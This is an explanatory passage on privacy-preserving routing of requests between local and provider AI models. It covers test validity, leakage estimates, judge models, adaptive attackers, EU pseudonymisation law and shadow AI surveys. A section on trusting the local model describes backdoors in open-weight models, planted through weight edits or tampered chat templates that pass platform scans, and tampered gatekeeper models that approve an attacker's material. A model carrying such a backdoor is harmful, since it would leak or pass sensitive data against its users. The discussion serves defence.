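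Politis and Pappas applied these verdicts to their own company's earlier experiments on split training, in which a device and a server train a divided model together. An attack's result could count in a system's favour only if the attack passed two checks. It had to find the private information in unprotected data, and it had to find nothing when the researchers shuffled the data so that there was nothing to find.

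In one experiment, researchers tested 19 versions of a system. They needed 24 attacks, or probes, to cover every kind of information and every channel, but only 4 passed the checks to qualify. Those four found breaches in 13 versions, and the faults in the other 20 probes don't cast doubt on those findings. Privacy in the remaining six versions was undetermined, and low scores from the unqualified probes would not have been evidence of safety. All six versions failed for other reasons, such as poor quality.

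In another experiment, the first test missed a leak because it covered only the activations. The device mixed decoys with the real activations so that the server couldn't tell which ones came from the user's text, and the success of attacks on the activations stayed within the agreed limit. But during training, the device also sent gradients, which the server uses to adjust its layers. The decoys had no effect on the training error, so their gradients were exactly zero. This let the server pick out the decoys in all 4,096 exchanges that the researchers inspected in each of nine runs.

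This revealed which activations were real, but not the words they came from. A separate attack that tried to recover the words beat a constant guess by only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points. Even so, attacks that used both channels exceeded the limit that attacks on the activations alone had stayed within. Limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise hid the decoys again with little loss of quality, although nobody tried stronger attacks on the noisy gradients.

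A clinic would make the same mistake if it tested the wording of its requests but not the attached files, the account name or the record of which model answered.

### Results stretched too far

Some claims fail because the attacker in the test had less access than the real provider. In one experiment, the device multiplied its activations by a secret matrix Q before sending them. Someone listening on the network without Q recovered 3.71% of the tokens on average and 5.73% in the worst session. But the server needs Q to undo the multiplication, so anyone who controls the server can read the original activations. The test found little leakage to the listener and did not cover the provider.

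Politis and Pappas prove that an observer that sees everything another sees, and more, can attack at least as well, because it can ignore the extra information and copy the other's attack. If the weaker observer's attack succeeds, the stronger observer can therefore succeed too, but a failed attack by the weaker observer doesn't show that the stronger one would fail.

Estimates of leakage can mislead in a similar way. Some researchers train a neural network to estimate mutual information, the amount that the transmitted data Z reveals about the private text X. The network produces a number L for which, apart from sampling error,

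L ≤ true mutual information between X and Z

The true leakage can be far higher than the estimate L. Suppose a device sends one of 256 equally likely symbols unaltered. The server receives the whole symbol, which is 8 bits of information, but a network that always outputs zero gives L = 0. A low L may therefore mean only that the network failed to find the leak.

Politis and Pappas chose these cases after they knew the outcomes, and the experiments share code and data, so the counts don't show how common such faults are elsewhere. Most routing systems also run models that are already trained and send no gradients, so the numbers are of little use for judging them, but the verdicts apply to them equally.

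### Lists and judges

Tests of rewriting usually either count private items from a list or ask a language model to look for leaks. In *Need to Know*, the two methods gave very different results for the same rewriter. Language models often make the lists too. For the real chatbot queries in that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini chose queries that seemed to contain unneeded private details, and GPT-4o marked the details. If both models overlooked a fact, the test can't count it as a leak.

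The automatic check also needs a cut-off for paraphrases. The researchers used separate examples to set it at 0.3 on a scale of similarity in meaning. If the list contains "Crohn's disease" and the rewrite mentions "a long-term bowel condition", the result may depend on that cut-off, although a provider would understand both phrases.

A judge model's errors can raise or lower the measured leak rate. If the judge misses a fifth of the requests that leak, a true leak rate of 10% looks like 8%. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, a system that leaks nothing appears to leak 5% of the time. A small measured difference between two systems may therefore come from the judge's errors.

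People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including requests that it passed, since those contain the leaks it missed. Using a judge from a different model family than the rewriter also helps, because two models from the same family may miss the same private details.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack around it. Politis and Pappas cite a study of face images in which adaptive attacks revealed between 1.16 and 6.59 times as much leakage as ordinary ones. Ordinary attacks therefore revealed nearly all of the leakage for some defences but missed most of it for others.

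A realistic test of the clinic's rewriter would give the attacker everything the provider has, including months of requests from the same account, their timing, the provider's replies and web access. The attacker should also know which trusted model the clinic uses and what instructions it follows. If the model is open-weight, the provider can download it, run thousands of invented patient files through it, and train another model to reconstruct the files from the rewritten requests. Only the real files and any encryption keys should be kept from the attacker.

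Researchers would need to set the acceptable leakage and the attacker's budget in advance. They would run the same attack on unaltered requests to show that it works, and on mismatched files to measure how often it succeeds by chance. They should report results for the most exposed patients as well as the average. They would also need to measure answer quality on the same requests and at the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could report privacy from a cautious setting and quality from a permissive one.

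If this attacker fails, the researchers can still conclude only that they detected no leakage, and they should repeat the test when better models appear. Setting an upper limit on leakage requires a proof, such as those behind differential privacy and ADLER's budget, and a proof holds only if its assumptions do.

### Trusting the local model

Nearly every design assumes that the trusted side works as intended. The clinic may control the machine, but another organisation made the model, and strangers wrote some of its input.

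*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model by making small changes to its weights. Conventional checks on a file's origin may not reveal the backdoor. The paper's screening tool can help investigators decide which models to examine, but it can't certify that a model is clean. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that safe file formats prevent attacks hidden in the way software loads a model, but don't stop the model itself from behaving maliciously.

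An attacker may not need to change the model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports tests on 18 open-weight models that tampered only with an accompanying file. The models behaved normally on ordinary inputs, and the tampered files passed the automated security scans on the largest platform for sharing such models.

Models that act as gatekeepers can also be tampered with. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes how a tampered content-moderation model could approve material its attacker chose. A tampered sensitivity gate could similarly send the untrusted model requests it should keep local.

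These experiments show that tampering is possible, but not how many published models have been tampered with. The clinic can reduce the risk by downloading a model from its original developer and comparing the files with the published hashes. The comparison detects changes made after publication, but not a fault present from the start. The clinic can also block the trusted model's internet access and run a simple program that searches each outgoing payload for the patient's name and numbers. The program would catch exact copies even if the model had been tampered with, though it could miss a paraphrase.

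An honest model can also make mistakes because of what it reads. The insurer's refusal letter is part of Ruth Palmer's file, so the insurer controls some of the text that the gate and the trusted model process. The provider's replies also bring in outside text. Seeam and colleagues found that PrivScope gave similar protection with five different local models, but their study covered only accidental disclosure, not deliberate attacks.

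Sensitivity labels that software attaches at the source are harder to manipulate. Whatever the insurer writes in its letter, the letter still came from a confidential patient file. A system that lets a model override those labels gives up part of this advantage.

### Private answers can still be wrong

Keeping data from a provider does nothing to make the answer correct, even when a strong model writes it inside an enclave.

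Quality tests can give false reassurance too. In one experiment that Politis and Pappas reviewed, the model's average prediction error rose by only 0.034 nats, within the agreed limit, but the share of answer tokens it predicted correctly fell from 34.8% to 18.2%. The result comes from one saved version of one model, but it shows that an average over all the text can hide a large drop in accuracy on the answers.

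### When cleaned data is still personal data

An organisation may also assume that data protection law no longer applies once it has replaced the names. EU law calls replacing names pseudonymisation if someone keeps separate information, such as the clinic's table of placeholders, that can link the data back to a person.

The leading ruling, EDPS v SRB, concerned a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept to itself the information that linked the codes to people. Some of these shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

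The EU Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it. The case concerned pseudonymised comments that the SRB had shared with Deloitte. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which could identify who wrote them. The full text, on the legal database Lexploria, sets two conditions for them not to be personal data for Deloitte. Deloitte had to be unable to undo the pseudonymisation, and the pseudonymisation had to stop it from identifying the writers by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information.

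The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. The Court judged that duty from the SRB's point of view when it collected the comments, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify anyone. A clinic that plans to send pseudonymised requests to an AI provider should therefore expect to mention this in its privacy notice. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court treats their definition of personal data as essentially the same as the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

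The second condition is difficult to meet if the request still contains the patient's age, job and town. Later guidance suggests many AI services can't rely on the ruling at all. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data only on another organisation's behalf is a processor, and a business AI service that just answers the clinic's requests would usually be one. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) notes that the Court didn't examine whether a processor's position should be judged separately, and the UK regulator's guidance says it shouldn't be.

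The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, takes the same view. If data is personal for the organisation in charge of it, it is also personal for that organisation's processor. The clinic knows which patient a cleaned request is about, so the request would be personal data in the provider's hands even if the provider could never identify her. If the provider used the requests for its own purposes, whether they were personal data would probably depend on its own ability to identify people, as it does for the independent research institute in one of the board's examples.

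The draft also rejects two common arguments for treating data as anonymous. A contract that forbids the provider from identifying anyone can support technical protection, but it doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The board warns against relying on a company's lack of motive, because motives can change and identification can happen by accident. The assessment does consider the cost and time needed to identify someone. AI has reduced both, as shown by the search agents that named forum users for a few dollars each. The board advises organisations to reassess anonymised data periodically.

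These rules are not final. The board accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in light of the ruling. A draft from the member states removed that change in February, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). A further draft from May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

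For now, a European clinic should treat its cleaned requests as personal data. Cleaning them can still reduce the harm from a leak, but it is unlikely to free the clinic from its duties to the patient.

### What each design can promise

The table shows the strongest kind of provider each design can protect data from, and what must be true for that protection to hold.

| Design | What it protects | Strongest provider | What has to be true |
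|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-request routing | Requests that stay local | Malicious | The gate recognises every sensitive request, and no fallback sends one out |
| Placeholders and rewriting | Details that the software finds and removes | Honest-but-curious | The remaining facts don't identify anyone, even across many requests |
| Disguised tasks | The subject and purpose of a request | Honest-but-curious | The provider doesn't recognise the disguise |
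| Planning over an abstract copy | The contents of files | Honest-but-curious (untested against a malicious one) | The categories reveal little, and local software blocks unsafe steps |
| Getting help before opening the data | Private records | Malicious | The question is harmless, and nothing goes back to the provider afterwards |
| ADLER's disclosure budget | The document, beyond a set average amount of information | Malicious | The public view is harmless, the budget is small, and timing reveals nothing |
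| Differential privacy | The original text, up to a limit set by ε | Malicious | The total ε over all outputs is small |
| Split inference | Very little | Neither kind, if the provider can copy or approximate the local layers | The provider can't work back from the activations |
| Enclave | Requests and answers | Malicious | The device checks the attestation, and neither the chips nor the approved software has a usable flaw |
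| Homomorphic encryption | Requests and answers | Malicious | The encryption is sound, and the key stays on the device |

Every row also holds only if the user's own device and trusted model are secure. "Malicious" refers only to attempts to obtain data, since none of these designs can make a malicious provider answer honestly. Not all of them hide that a request was made, when it was made, or how long the answer was.

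The kind of provider a design protects against matters less if the assumption in the last column is unlikely to hold. Whole-request routing protects against a malicious provider in principle, but if the gate misses a tenth of sensitive requests, the provider receives that tenth in full. A rewriter with weaker formal protection might disclose less in practice.

### Compared with pasting everything into a chatbot

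Someone defending an imperfect system could reply that the realistic alternative is often worse, because staff who have no useful approved tool may paste the whole file into a public chatbot.

Surveys suggest this is common. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes a Lenovo survey in which between a fifth and a third of workers used AI outside their IT department's control. The survey covered 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

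A Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees in August 2025 found a higher rate, with 59% using AI tools their employer hadn't approved. *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces* reports that 75% of those users had shared potentially sensitive information, or about 44% of everyone surveyed. More than half said their direct manager supported the practice. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* attributes such use to approved tools that don't meet employees' needs. If that is right, an employer that offers only a weak local model may drive people to public chatbots.

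Approving a tool doesn't solve the problem alone. In a BlackFog (2026) survey of 2,000 people, 34% admitted to using free versions of company-approved tools, and the free versions may have different terms for storing data. BlackFog sells software that prevents data leaks, so it benefits from alarming results. All these surveys also depend on what people admit, and "potentially sensitive" can cover anything from a customer's first name to a medical file.

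Whether a rewriting system reduces disclosure depends on what staff did before. Let u be the share of private requests that they used to paste into public chatbots unaltered, and v the share that they still paste after the system arrives. The rest now go through the rewriter, which lets a share L of the private items through. If every request has the same number of private items, the system reduces disclosure when

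u > v + (1 − v) × L

Suppose staff used to paste 30% of private requests into chatbots, the system cuts this to 10%, and the rewriter leaks 8% of private items. Total disclosure falls from 30% to about 17%. If staff used to paste only 10% and now paste 5%, disclosure rises from 10% to almost 13%, because the rewriter now handles requests that people used to keep inside the clinic.

People may also send more private material if they believe the software protects it. In the first example, if the number of private requests doubled, more items would be disclosed in total than before the system arrived. The surveys don't show how a routing system changes behaviour, so a clinic would have to measure its own use before and after.

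Imperfect protection is therefore easiest to defend where unapproved use is already widespread and staff switch to the new tool, and harder to defend where people mostly follow the rules. How the clinic describes the tool matters in both cases. Under the EDPB's draft, organisations should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" when people are still identifiable. The same rule would suit the message staff see before sending a request, because someone who reads "anonymised" has little reason to remove the name of the town.
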